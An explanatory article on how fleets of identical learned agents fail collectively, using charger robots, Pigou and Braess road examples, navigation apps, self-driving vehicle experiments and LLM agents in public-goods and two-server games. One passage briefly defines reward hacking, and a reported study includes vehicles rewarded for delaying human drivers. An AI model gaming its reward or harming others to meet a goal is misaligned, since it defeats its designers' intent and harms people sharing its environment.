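# When the best policy for one agent is bad for many: collective failure in fleets of identical learned agents

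## One agent's best policy and the best policy for a fleet

A learned agent is a computer program that acquired its behaviour through training rather than from hand-written rules. Such programs drive taxis, trade shares, screen job applications and carry out tasks on the web. Training is expensive and copying is nearly free, so a company that has trained one good agent usually runs many copies of it side by side. Collective failure is a poor result that these copies produce together, even though each one pursues exactly the goal its designer set. Human drivers have the same problem when a short cut that saves ten minutes for the one driver who knows it becomes jammed because every driver has learned of it.

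Economists, traffic engineers and game theorists have studied for decades how choices that are best for each individual can be bad for the group, mostly among people and firms. AI safety researchers took up the subject late. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the vast majority of their work had dealt with a single AI system, often serving a single human. Yet developers already train agents alongside copies of the same agent. In *TerraZero* (2026), a simulator for self-driving cars, one policy controls every learning car on the road.

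### Policy, reward and equilibrium

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The rule may involve chance, as in "take the left lane with probability 0.7". A reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over a task. A fleet is a group of agents that run the same or nearly the same policy in the same environment.

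For a single agent, the best policy is the one with the highest return. Game theorists judge outcomes by several criteria, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the main ones are all equivalent to highest return when there is only one agent. With two agents they are no longer equivalent, and three more terms are needed. A best response is the policy that gives one agent the most reward while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing alone. Total welfare is the sum of all the agents' returns.

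An equilibrium can have very low welfare. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Its welfare is 2, compared with 6 if both cooperate.

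### Four candidates for "best"

Suppose the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same abilities and the same kind of reward, and swapping two of them changes nothing. Let V(a, b) be the return of one agent that runs policy a while all the others run policy b. "Best" can then mean four different things.

- The solo policy is the a that maximises V(a, ∅), where ∅ means that the others stay away.
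- A symmetric equilibrium is a policy b with V(b, b) ≥ V(a, b) for every a. It is a best response to a crowd of its own copies.
- The best shared policy is the a that maximises V(a, a), the return per agent when everyone runs a independently.
- The joint optimum is the highest total return when the agents may run different policies. V has room for only two policies, so this one needs a list a₁, …, aₙ, one entry per agent.

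The symmetric equilibrium and the best shared policy are easy to confuse because every agent follows the same policy in both. A policy is a symmetric equilibrium if no agent can do better by switching while the others keep it, whereas the best shared policy is the one that gives the best result when the whole fleet adopts it.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give an example in which a policy that is optimal for one agent, given what the other does, is the worst policy for both to share. Two self-driving taxis must each drive to the home district or the work district. The groups of passengers are large, so the taxis earn 1 if they go to the same place and 0 otherwise. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other expects ½ whatever it does, so two coin-tossing taxis are in equilibrium. Any other shared policy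 would do better, and always driving home would earn them 1 every time.

The joint optimum is always at least as good as the best shared policy, because giving every agent the same policy is one of the possible joint assignments. The best shared policy is always at least as good for the fleet as the solo policy or any symmetric equilibrium, because those are shared policies too. Between the solo policy and an equilibrium, either can be better for the fleet. For example, robots might be able to save battery by driving slowly or get ahead in a queue by driving fast. A robot on its own drives slowly. In a fleet, the robots all race at equilibrium, which drains their batteries without shortening the queue, so the fleet would do better if every robot used the solo policy.

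### Ten robots and two chargers

Ten identical robots arrive together at a depot with two chargers. The fast one takes 10 minutes per robot and the slow one takes 30. Each robot picks a charger without seeing the others' picks and stays with it. Each charger then takes its robots one at a time in random order. A robot's return is minus its own finishing time. Computer scientists call this a scheduling game. *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling* (2011) analyzes games in which each job chooses a machine to minimize its own completion time, and random order is one of the rules a machine may use to process its queue.

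A lone robot has an easy choice. It takes the fast charger and finishes in 10 minutes.

For a robot in company, let each of the other nine choose the fast charger with probability q. On average 9q of them go there. Each one is ahead of our robot half the time, so the robot waits for 4.5q others at 10 minutes each, and then charges for 10 minutes itself. The same reasoning applies at the slow charger with 9(1 − q) others and 30 minutes each. The expected finishing times are

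fast: 10 + 45q

slow: 30 + 135(1 − q) = 165 − 135q

and a robot that picks the fast charger with probability p has the return

V(p, q) = −[p(10 + 45q) + (1 − p)(165 − 135q)].

If all ten robots copy the solo policy, then p = q = 1 and the mean finishing time is 55 minutes. Counting directly gives the same mean, since the robots finish at 10, 20, and so on up to 100 minutes.

It is not an equilibrium for all ten robots to use the fast charger, because a robot that switched to the empty slow charger would finish in 30 minutes. It is not an equilibrium for all ten to use the slow charger either, because their mean finishing time would be 165 minutes and a robot that switched would finish in 10. In a symmetric equilibrium, the robots must therefore randomise between the chargers. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004) point out in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* that every finite symmetric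 game has a symmetric equilibrium, as a special case of Nash's theorem. A robot will randomise only if both chargers give the same expected finishing time, which requires 10 + 45q = 165 − 135q, where q is the probability that each robot chooses the fast charger. This gives q = 155/180, or about 0.861, and an expected finishing time of 48.75 minutes at either charger.

To find the best shared policy, we set p = q before minimizing, so the mean finishing time becomes 180p² − 290p + 165. The mean is lowest at p = 290/360, or about 0.806, where it is 48.19 minutes.

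The fleet's mean finishing time is lowest when eight of the ten robots use the fast charger and two use the slow one. Robots finish at 10, 20, 30 minutes and so on at the fast charger, and at 30, 60, 90 minutes and so on at the slow one. The ten earliest of these times are 10 to 80 at the fast charger and 30 and 60 at the slow one, which add up to 450 minutes, a mean of 45. Sending seven robots to the fast charger raises the mean to 46 minutes, and sending nine raises it to 48.

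| How the robots choose | Chance of the fast charger | Mean finishing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the solo policy | 1 | 55 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.861 | 48.75 |
| Best shared policy | 0.806 | 48.19 |
| Eight robots sent to fast, two to slow | fixed roles | 45 |

Ten minutes separate the first row from the last. Each step down the table removes a loss with its own cause.

### Training as if alone: 6.25 minutes

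The solo policy maximises V(a, ∅), but when every robot in the depot runs it, the result is V(a, a). If the nine other robots use the fast charger, a robot does better by its own objective at the slow one, so the fleet can get from 55 to 48.75 without any robot sacrificing its own performance. The solo policy fails here because its training environment contained no queue.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a broader version of this fault. Standard training assumes that how the environment responds does not depend on the policy. Deployment breaks this assumption because people, institutions and other programs observe the policy and adapt to it. The charger robots show that the fault can occur without adaptation, since nine copies that never change their behaviour are enough to make the training environment inaccurate.

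Including the other robots in training does not solve the problem in one step, though. The best response to nine robots at the fast charger is to use the slow charger. If a developer computed that response and installed it in all ten robots, the mean would rise from 55 to 165. Garrido-Merchán shows formally that an agent that treats the others as part of its environment faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the others' policies stay fixed. An equilibrium policy must remain a best response when every robot uses it, which is a stricter requirement than being a good response to the fleet's previous policy.

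### Ignoring the cost to others: 0.56 minutes

At the equilibrium, a robot does equally well at either charger, but the other robots wait less if it chooses the slow one. A robot that joins a queue has a one-half chance of being placed ahead of any given robot there, which it then delays by one full charge. At the fast charger it meets 7.75 others on average and delays each by an average of 5 minutes, for a total of 38.75 minutes. At the slow charger it meets 1.25 others and delays each by an average of 15 minutes, for a total of 18.75. Moving one robot from the fast charger to the slow one would therefore leave that robot no worse off and save the others 20 minutes in total. The robot's return does not include those 20 minutes. Economists call this kind of effect on others an externality.

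At p = 0.806, a robot's expected finishing time plus the delay it imposes on the others is 82.5 minutes at either charger. At the fast charger, it expects to finish after 46.25 minutes and delays the others by 36.25. At the slow one, it expects to finish after 56.25 minutes and delays the others by 26.25. A robot minimizing only its own finishing time would always choose the fast charger, where it expects to finish 10 minutes sooner, so the best shared policy is not an equilibrium.

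*Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers* shows the direction of the error in a model where customers arrive at random and must choose a server without seeing the queues. Self-interested customers systematically overload the servers with the lowest average service cost. The paper attributes the entire difference from the social optimum to customers ignoring the inconvenience they cause others.

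The loss is about one per cent with these chargers, but it may be quite different in other cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is both the best shared policy and the joint optimum, so the entire gap between 2 and 6 comes from ignoring the other agent. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

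### No way to take different roles: 3.19 minutes

When all ten robots run the best shared policy, an average of 8.06 go to the fast charger, which is almost exactly the ideal eight. They still lose more than three minutes each, because the number varies from one occasion to the next. Exactly eight robots go to the fast charger on only 30 per cent of occasions, and all ten go on 11 or 12 per cent.

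With m robots at the fast charger, the total finishing time is 20m² − 310m + 1650 minutes. Because m is squared, random variation in m raises the expected total by 20 times the variance of m. Ten independent choices with probability 0.806 have a variance of 10 × 0.806 × 0.194, or 1.57, so the variation adds 31.3 minutes to the fleet's total, or 3.13 per robot, which is nearly the whole loss. The copies can behave differently only through private randomness, which also makes them miss the right split.

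Emmons and colleagues give a smaller example. Two identical taxis face one group that wants to go home and one that wants to go to work. They earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they don't. If they must share a policy, they do best when each tosses a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

Much worse cases exist. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a proof about n agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. The best shared policy is again to toss a fair coin, which earns 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, or 1/512 for ten agents. The result is this severe partly because the reward depends on which agents choose which number. If any five-to-five split counted, ten agents tossing coins would succeed about a quarter of the time.

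The loss can also be negligible. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Copies of one policy that choose randomly between b and c would produce the second pattern at most 39 per cent of the time, so they should all choose a, which earns only slightly less than the best possible reward.

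Language-model agents show the effect too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that a well-informed group can still leave capacity idle because its agents respond to the same input with the same probabilities. A similar problem can arise in training, where a policy that plays only against itself can settle into perfectly symmetric behaviour. To guard against this, *TerraZero* varies the cars' dynamics and rewards from one agent to the next and adds road users that the policy does not control.

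All this assumes that nothing distinguishes the copies. If each robot could read its own serial number, they could all run the policy "numbers 1 to 8 go to the fast charger, 9 and 10 to the slow one", which would reach 45. A shared random draw would also work, provided that each robot learns its own part of the result. Garrido-Merchán shows this for the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or go straight. When both randomise privately at the equilibrium, their welfare is 9.33. When each instead receives a private instruction based on a shared random draw, their welfare rises to 10.5, although the rewards for each outcome are unchanged. Neither driver gains by disobeying the instruction.

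### How much of this is selfishness?

When eight robots use the fast charger and two use the slow one, each robot expects to finish after 45 minutes. A robot that moved from the fast charger to the slow one would expect to take 60 minutes, and one that moved the other way would expect to take 50. Even if each robot considers only its own finishing time, none has a reason to switch, so the joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium. No robot makes a sacrifice for it, since all ten have the same expected finishing time.

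Cheng and colleagues proved that every symmetric game with two strategies has an equilibrium without randomness, so its existence here doesn't depend on the particular numbers. *Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2010) proves the same for a wide class of scheduling games in which machines use a randomised serving rule. Neither result guarantees that the equilibrium is optimal, though it is in this example.

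Selfishness therefore accounts for at most 0.56 minutes in this example, and even that figure depends on the order of repairs. If the designer assigns roles first, selfish robots stay at 45 minutes and there is no externality left to correct. If the designer first makes the robots perfectly unselfish, by rewarding each robot with minus the fleet's mean finishing time, they stop at 48.19 minutes. The robots then have a common payoff, and Emmons and colleagues proved that in a symmetric game of this kind, any policy that is locally optimal among shared policies is a Nash equilibrium. No robot can then improve the result by changing alone, but two can improve it together. If one raises its chance of using the fast charger by d and another lowers its chance by d, the fleet's total finishing time falls by 40d² minutes. Identical copies can't make this change because it requires them to start taking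 different roles.

Bad reward design may not explain the whole example. A reward is misspecified when maximising it gives a result that its designer did not want, even for a single agent acting alone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a training reward that fails to rank outcomes as the designer's true objective does. The agent may then do exactly what the reward specifies and so expose the mismatch with what its designer intended, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls reward hacking.

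The charger robots' reward passes that test, because a lone robot that minimises its finishing time does exactly what its owner wants. A critic could fairly reply that the owner wanted a short mean time for the fleet and wrote down something else. Rewriting the reward to match that goal exactly would recover the 0.56 minutes, but the other 3.19 would remain.

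## Costs that each agent leaves out: congestion on shared roads

Each charger robot ignored the delay it caused the others, but the robots lost only about one per cent as a result. On roads, the same omission can cause much larger losses. Training the agents together doesn't help, because the bad outcome is an equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

### Pigou's two roads

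The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920. Many drivers want to get from one town to another, and each can take one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster whenever anyone stays off it. Drivers who care only about their own time therefore all take it, and every trip takes an hour. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech show that this is the only equilibrium. If some drivers were on the wide road, the narrow one would take less than an hour and they would switch.

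When a fraction x takes the narrow road, the average trip lasts

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1 hours,

which is smallest at x = ½, where it is ¾ of an hour. Half the drivers then arrive in 30 minutes and the other half still need an hour, so nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium. But each driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching, and so the arrangement falls apart if everyone chooses freely.

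An extra driver on the narrow road spends x hours there and also delays the drivers already on it by x hours in total. When everyone is on the narrow road, each driver adds a full hour to the others' combined travel time. A driver on the wide road doesn't delay anyone. The drivers' own travel times don't reflect this difference.

"Take the narrow road" is both the solo policy for one car and the symmetric equilibrium for a fleet. A developer who trained one car on empty roads would therefore get the same policy as a developer who trained thousands of copies together. The best shared policy, however, is for each car to choose its road by tossing a fair coin.

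### A free shortcut that costs everyone 15 minutes

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make every driver slower. University of Toronto lecture slides use a version with 4,000 commuters, who can go from start to finish through junction A or junction B. The road from the start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to the finish always takes 45 minutes. The other route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order, with 45 minutes to B and then T/100 minutes to the finish. At equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route, and everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

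Suppose the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to use it needs only about 40 minutes, 20 to A and 20 from B. Other drivers follow. The road to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road to B. For the same reason, a driver at A always saves time by crossing to B. At the new equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

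The shortcut could reduce the average trip time slightly if only some drivers used it. If 500 drivers took it and the rest divided evenly between the old routes, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than before. Those 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, so each of the 3,500 would want to join them.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. It is 1/(¾) = 4/3 for Pigou's roads. For the commuters, it was 1 before the shortcut opened and 80/64.7, or about 1.24, afterward.

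*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that, in the worst case, selfish routing makes total travel time 4/3 of the minimum, whatever the network's size or shape, if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic. The model treats each driver as a negligible part of the traffic. It also covers networks where software picks the shortest path for each user, because this leads to the same equilibrium.

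The theorem has a short proof. Suppose a road's delay is ax + b when x drivers use it, where a and b are nonnegative. Let f be the number of drivers on that road at equilibrium and y the number at the optimum.

1. Freeze every road's delay at its equilibrium value, af + b. Every driver is already on a quickest route at these delays, so moving the drivers to their optimal routes can't lower the total. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum of y(af + b) over all roads.
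2. The true delay at the optimum is ay + b. The sum in step 1 therefore exceeds the true optimal cost by ay(f − y) on each road.
3. The product y(f − y) is largest when y is half of f, where it equals f²/4. The excess on a road is thus at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of that road's equilibrium cost, f(af + b).
4. Adding up the roads gives: equilibrium cost ≤ optimal cost + ¼ of equilibrium cost. Three quarters of the equilibrium cost is then at most the optimal cost, which is the 4/3 bound.

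All of these inequalities hold with equality on Pigou's roads. The Georgia Tech notes split the argument similarly, first bounding the loss on Pigou's two roads and then showing that no network does worse.

The price of anarchy can be much higher when delay is not linear in traffic. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays quick until it is nearly full and then slows sharply. The equilibrium trip still lasts an hour. The optimum keeps 21 per cent of drivers off the narrow road and cuts the average trip to 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. They also proved that, for any continuous delay that never falls as traffic grows, total travel time at equilibrium is no more than under the best routing of twice as much traffic. If a toll or a term in the reward also made each driver account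 for the delay imposed on others, selfish choices would produce the optimum in a wide class of these networks.

Mean-field games extend this kind of model to very large populations of identical agents whose situations change over time. They represent the other agents by a distribution m, the share of the population in each state or on each road. Let J(a, m) be the cost to one agent that runs policy a in a population m, and let m(a) be the distribution that results when everyone runs a. A policy b is an equilibrium if a = b minimises J(a, m(b)), with the crowd held fixed. The best shared policy minimises J(a, m(a)), where the crowd changes with the policy. For Pigou's roads, an agent that takes the narrow road with probability p, in a crowd that does so with probability q, has the cost J = pq + 1 − p. Minimising J with q held fixed leads to the equilibrium p = q = 1, with a cost of 1. Setting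 q = p before minimising gives the best shared policy, p = ½, with a cost of ¾. In a huge population almost exactly half of the coins come up heads, so the random variation that delayed the ten charger robots by three minutes each disappears, and only the cost that each agent leaves out remains.

### What navigation apps do to traffic

These models assume that drivers know which route is fastest. Navigation apps tell them, and an app that gives each driver the route that is fastest for that driver turns its users into something like a fleet with one selfish policy.

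*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Google changed its Maps routing in ten large US cities for six months. The researchers picked roughly 100 congested road segments in each city. On some days Maps gave its usual routes, and on others it steered trips away from those segments when an alternative took about as long. Fewer than 2 per cent of observed trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by a median of about 2 per cent on the targeted segments, and by about 0.35 per cent on all the segments affected, including those that received the diverted traffic.

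Diverting these drivers follows the same logic as moving a robot that is indifferent between the two chargers, since they give up little and other drivers gain. The experiment is good evidence that traffic can improve when some drivers don't take their individually fastest route, though the improvement was small at this scale. It doesn't measure the whole gap between equilibrium and optimum, since Google moved so few trips and only to routes of similar length. Faster segments also don't show that total delay fell, because a diverted trip may cover more road.

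Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using real route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They raised the share of drivers who follow an app from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, while the remaining drivers took the fastest route with random errors. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use had fallen by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 10 to 14 per cent in Rome and 4 to 7 per cent in Milan.

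The effect on CO₂ emissions, which rise with congestion, was less uniform. In heavy traffic, navigation apps reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but in many cases the benefit shrank as adoption grew. In Rome, emissions at high adoption were 0.5 to 9 per cent higher than without apps for four of the six services. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when every driver used them. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes each car's fuel use into account, showed much the same pattern as the other services.

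Pigou's problem may explain only part of the loss in Rome. The rest may come from a policy that doesn't account for its own copies, as when all ten robots queued at the fast charger. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on typical traffic, so the recommendations didn't respond to the jams that the simulated cars created. At a true equilibrium, some drivers would have left the crowded roads for quicker ones.

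*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) examines cars that do respond, by changing route during the trip. When every car did so, 7,000 kilometres of local roads received extra traffic in the morning peak. Three quarters of that length gained fewer than six vehicles, but 110 kilometres became newly congested. The simulation also allows a rare comparison with equilibrium, where each driver has settled on a route that is individually best. Total hours of delay were nearly half as high at the computed equilibrium as under constant rerouting, and reaching it would not require any driver to become less selfish.

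The theory predicts the extra traffic on side streets. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017) works through an example from Pasadena, California, where drivers can leave the I-210 freeway for city streets. As more of them use an app, travel times on the routes converge until they are equal at about 17 per cent usage. The freeway may benefit, but the diverted cars end up on streets with traffic lights and stop signs, which handle through-traffic less efficiently.

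A navigation app can save its users time even if drivers as a whole lose time, just as the first driver on Braess's shortcut saved 25 minutes. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps users save 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average, and 12.5 per cent if the app changes their route. These savings don't rule out a loss for drivers as a whole. A lesser limitation is that the simulation used the lighter traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic.

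### Learning vehicles with six different rewards

If the problem is a cost missing from the reward, adding that cost should help. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, using a simulation of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. They let 1,200 human drivers learn their routes over 1,000 days, then replaced 377 of them with self-driving vehicles. Each vehicle had its own neural network and learned from its own trips which of three routes to take. The remaining humans kept their habits for 3,000 days while the vehicles learned, and then both groups adapted for another 2,000.

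All the self-driving vehicles in a run had the same kind of reward. Selfish vehicles minimised their own travel time, altruistic vehicles minimised the average for all traffic around them, and social vehicles gave equal weight to both. Collaborative vehicles combined their own time with that of other self-driving vehicles. Competitive vehicles tried to shorten their own trips and delay humans, while malicious vehicles tried only to delay humans. The table gives the travel time saved compared with the all-human period, so a negative number means slower trips.

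| Reward | Self-driving vehicles (%) | Human drivers (%) | All traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4.57 | −0.70 | 0.96 |
| Social | 4.21 | −0.66 | 0.87 |
| Collaborative | 4.28 | −0.71 | 0.86 |
| Competitive | 4.59 | −0.75 | 0.93 |
| Altruistic | −23.06 | 0.27 | −7.06 |
| Malicious | −36.29 | −5.43 | −15.12 |

The selfish vehicles crowded onto the best routes, and some humans moved to worse ones. But the vehicles gained more than the humans lost, so traffic as a whole improved. This was possible because the simulated humans chose routes with some randomness and hadn't reached an equilibrium to begin with.

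Surprisingly, the altruistic vehicles made traffic 7 per cent slower, even though their reward was the closest to the goal of the whole town. They could have taken the selfish vehicles' routes and scored better on average travel time, so they probably failed to learn, rather than altruism itself being harmful. One car's route barely changes an average over many cars, so each car has little to learn from. The experiment is also small, with three runs per reward, and the differences between the first four rows are too slight to rank them.

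### Hundreds of language-model agents

Congestion can also affect shared resources other than roads. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its own user best by sending many requests, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

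They tested agents in three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- In the collective risk game, every player receives two units if at least half of the group contributes. Players who don't contribute keep one unit besides.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows. If all of them harvest intensively in the first round, it is gone for good.

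In the public goods game, a contributor loses more as the group grows. Each contribution costs one unit and pays out two, split equally among the n members, so the contributor gets back 2/n. The contributor's net loss is 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, although the group as a whole gains one unit in both cases.

Willis and colleagues asked three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies and turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, or used a synonym for "selfish", and half asked for a collective one. They first mixed each model's two kinds of strategy in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Results generally worsened as the selfish share grew, but the models differed. Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game. In the common pool game, a group of 64 using only Gemini's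 collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.

A second experiment followed 512 simulated users who could change their assistants. In each generation, the users played in random groups, and then each compared payoffs with one other user. The more the other user had earned, the more likely they were to copy that user's model and attitude. The results below describe the populations after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from 0 for the lowest possible total to 100 for the highest.

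| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 (%) | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 (%) | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40 | 65 | 11 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18 | 57 | 9 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56 | 91 | 19 | 15 |

Selfish strategies spread because a free-rider earns more than a contributor in the same group, so users who compare payoffs tend to copy the free-rider. Small groups offer some protection. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will consist only of collective users, and the high earnings of those groups attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never be all collective.

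The selfishness in this experiment came from the prompts, and imitation selected for it. The users cared only about payoffs, and the agents couldn't communicate or build reputations. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of where such pressures lead, not as a forecast.

### Where equilibrium and optimum coincide

In the collective risk game, unlike the other two, the best outcome of a single round is an equilibrium. In that outcome, exactly half of the group contributes. A contributor who stopped would lose two units to save one, and a free-rider who started would give up a unit for nothing. The players' difficulty is working out who should contribute. A group in which nobody ever contributes scores 24 on the welfare scale, so the groups of 64, which scored 23, had in effect stopped trying. The costs that each player ignores can't fully explain that failure, because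 selfish players would have had no reason to leave the best outcome once they had reached it.

Congestion alone doesn't guarantee a loss either. Suppose two roads take x and 2x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on each. At equilibrium, two thirds of the drivers use the first road and one third use the second, and both roads take 40 minutes. A driver imposes the same total delay on others on either road, so no rearrangement would reduce the average travel time. Moving a few drivers can improve an equilibrium only if the delay they impose on others differs between the routes open to them.

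Before the shortcut opened, selfish choices gave the 4,000 commuters the best possible travel time, 65 minutes. If they had all run copies of one policy that always went through A, each trip would have taken 85 minutes. The equilibrium was already optimal, so the extra 20 minutes would have come entirely from 4,000 drivers making the same choice at once.

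## Identical agents reacting alike to the same information

Any one of those 4,000 drivers could have saved 40 minutes by going through B while the rest went through A, and a selfish driver would have done so. The crowd persists only because every driver runs the same policy on the same information, whereas on Pigou's roads it persists because nobody gains by leaving it.

Like the charger robots, copies that receive the same input choose with the same probabilities. If they can't see one another's choices, they can divide a task only by randomising, and even with the best probabilities they often fail to split it correctly.

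Many policies do worse because they barely randomise. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove the extreme case in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. Two players who are rewarded only for choosing differently get the lowest possible payoff if they use the same deterministic algorithm with the same input. In a game that rewards matching, they would get the highest.

An agent can also seem to work correctly when tested alone, yet make the same choice as its copies every time. Suppose 30 per cent of a fleet should take part in each job, and each agent takes part if the job's number, which all the agents see, ends in 0, 1 or 2. Each agent then takes part at the right rate, 30 per cent of the time, but on any given job either every agent takes part or none does.

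To measure the damage, let q be the ideal fraction, f the fraction of n agents that actually takes part, and (f − q)² the loss. If each agent takes part with the right frequency q, the expected loss is

q(1 − q)/n · [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices. With independent choices, ρ is 0 and the loss shrinks as the fleet grows. If all the agents always do the same thing, ρ is 1 and the loss stays at q(1 − q), however large the fleet.

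### The bar problem and the minority game

Economists call this difficulty the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide every week, without consulting one another, whether to go there. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people come, and they know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect few people and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

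In Arthur's simulation, each person had a different random selection of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and relied on whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. Arthur didn't say what would happen if everyone had the same rules. They would all see the same history and rely on the same rule, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week.

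In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. With 1,001 players, a split of 500 to 501 produces 500 winners, while a split of 1 to 1,000 produces only one, so large swings in the number of players on each side waste potential wins. Each player has a few strategies. A strategy is a table that gives the side to choose after every possible sequence of recent winning sides, and the player uses the one with the best record.

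Challet and Zhang also let the population evolve by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings became smaller when the copies could mutate, but exact copying filled the population with clones of the best player and led to "tremendous waste".

*The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, compares the players with people tossing coins. The comparison uses σ², the variance of the difference between the numbers of players on the two sides. If all N players toss fair coins, σ²/N is 1. When there are so few distinct strategies that many players' strategies overlap, σ grows in proportion to N and the players do far worse than coin-tossers. When their strategies differ enough, σ²/N falls below 1, so selfish players can waste less than coin-tossers.

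### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki and colleagues tested the same problem with language models in a two-server experiment published in November 2026. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, and each round they could send it to service A, send it to service B or wait. A had broken down and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. The researchers scripted the opening rounds so that nine agents remained with one round left, then showed all nine a correct record of a successful request at A.

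In that last round A could process six jobs and B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If all nine agents choose A, they complete six jobs and B is unused. Each agent then has a 6/9 chance of success, but one that switched to B would certainly succeed, so this is not an equilibrium. The possible results are similar to those of the ten charger robots.

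| How the nine agents choose | Chance of A | Expected jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 1 | 6 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Best shared policy | 0.74 | 7.40 |
| Seven sent to A, two to B | fixed roles | 8 |

Even at the best probability, nine independent agents complete all eight jobs only 54 per cent of the time. If all nine receive the same information, they cannot exceed 7.40, however much information that is.

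None of the five models reached that ceiling. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent 859 of their 864 requests to A, and their groups completed 6.00 to 6.04 jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both services but favoured the smaller one, and its groups completed only 4.88. Its agents varied their choices, but with the wrong probabilities.

The success record was still worth having. Without it, Sol's groups completed only 2.12 jobs because most agents didn't try the recovered service. With it, each agent was better informed, but they all went to the same service.

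The agents had not been told that nine jobs remained, which they might have needed to know to foresee the crowd. When Ezaki and colleagues gave Haiku and Luna that number, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna's share of requests to A did not change on average. Sol and Opus both reasoned before answering, but this did not solve the problem either.

Acting alike is harmless if there is enough room. Haiku and Luna lost nothing by crowding onto A when only six jobs remained or when the agents could retry in a second round.

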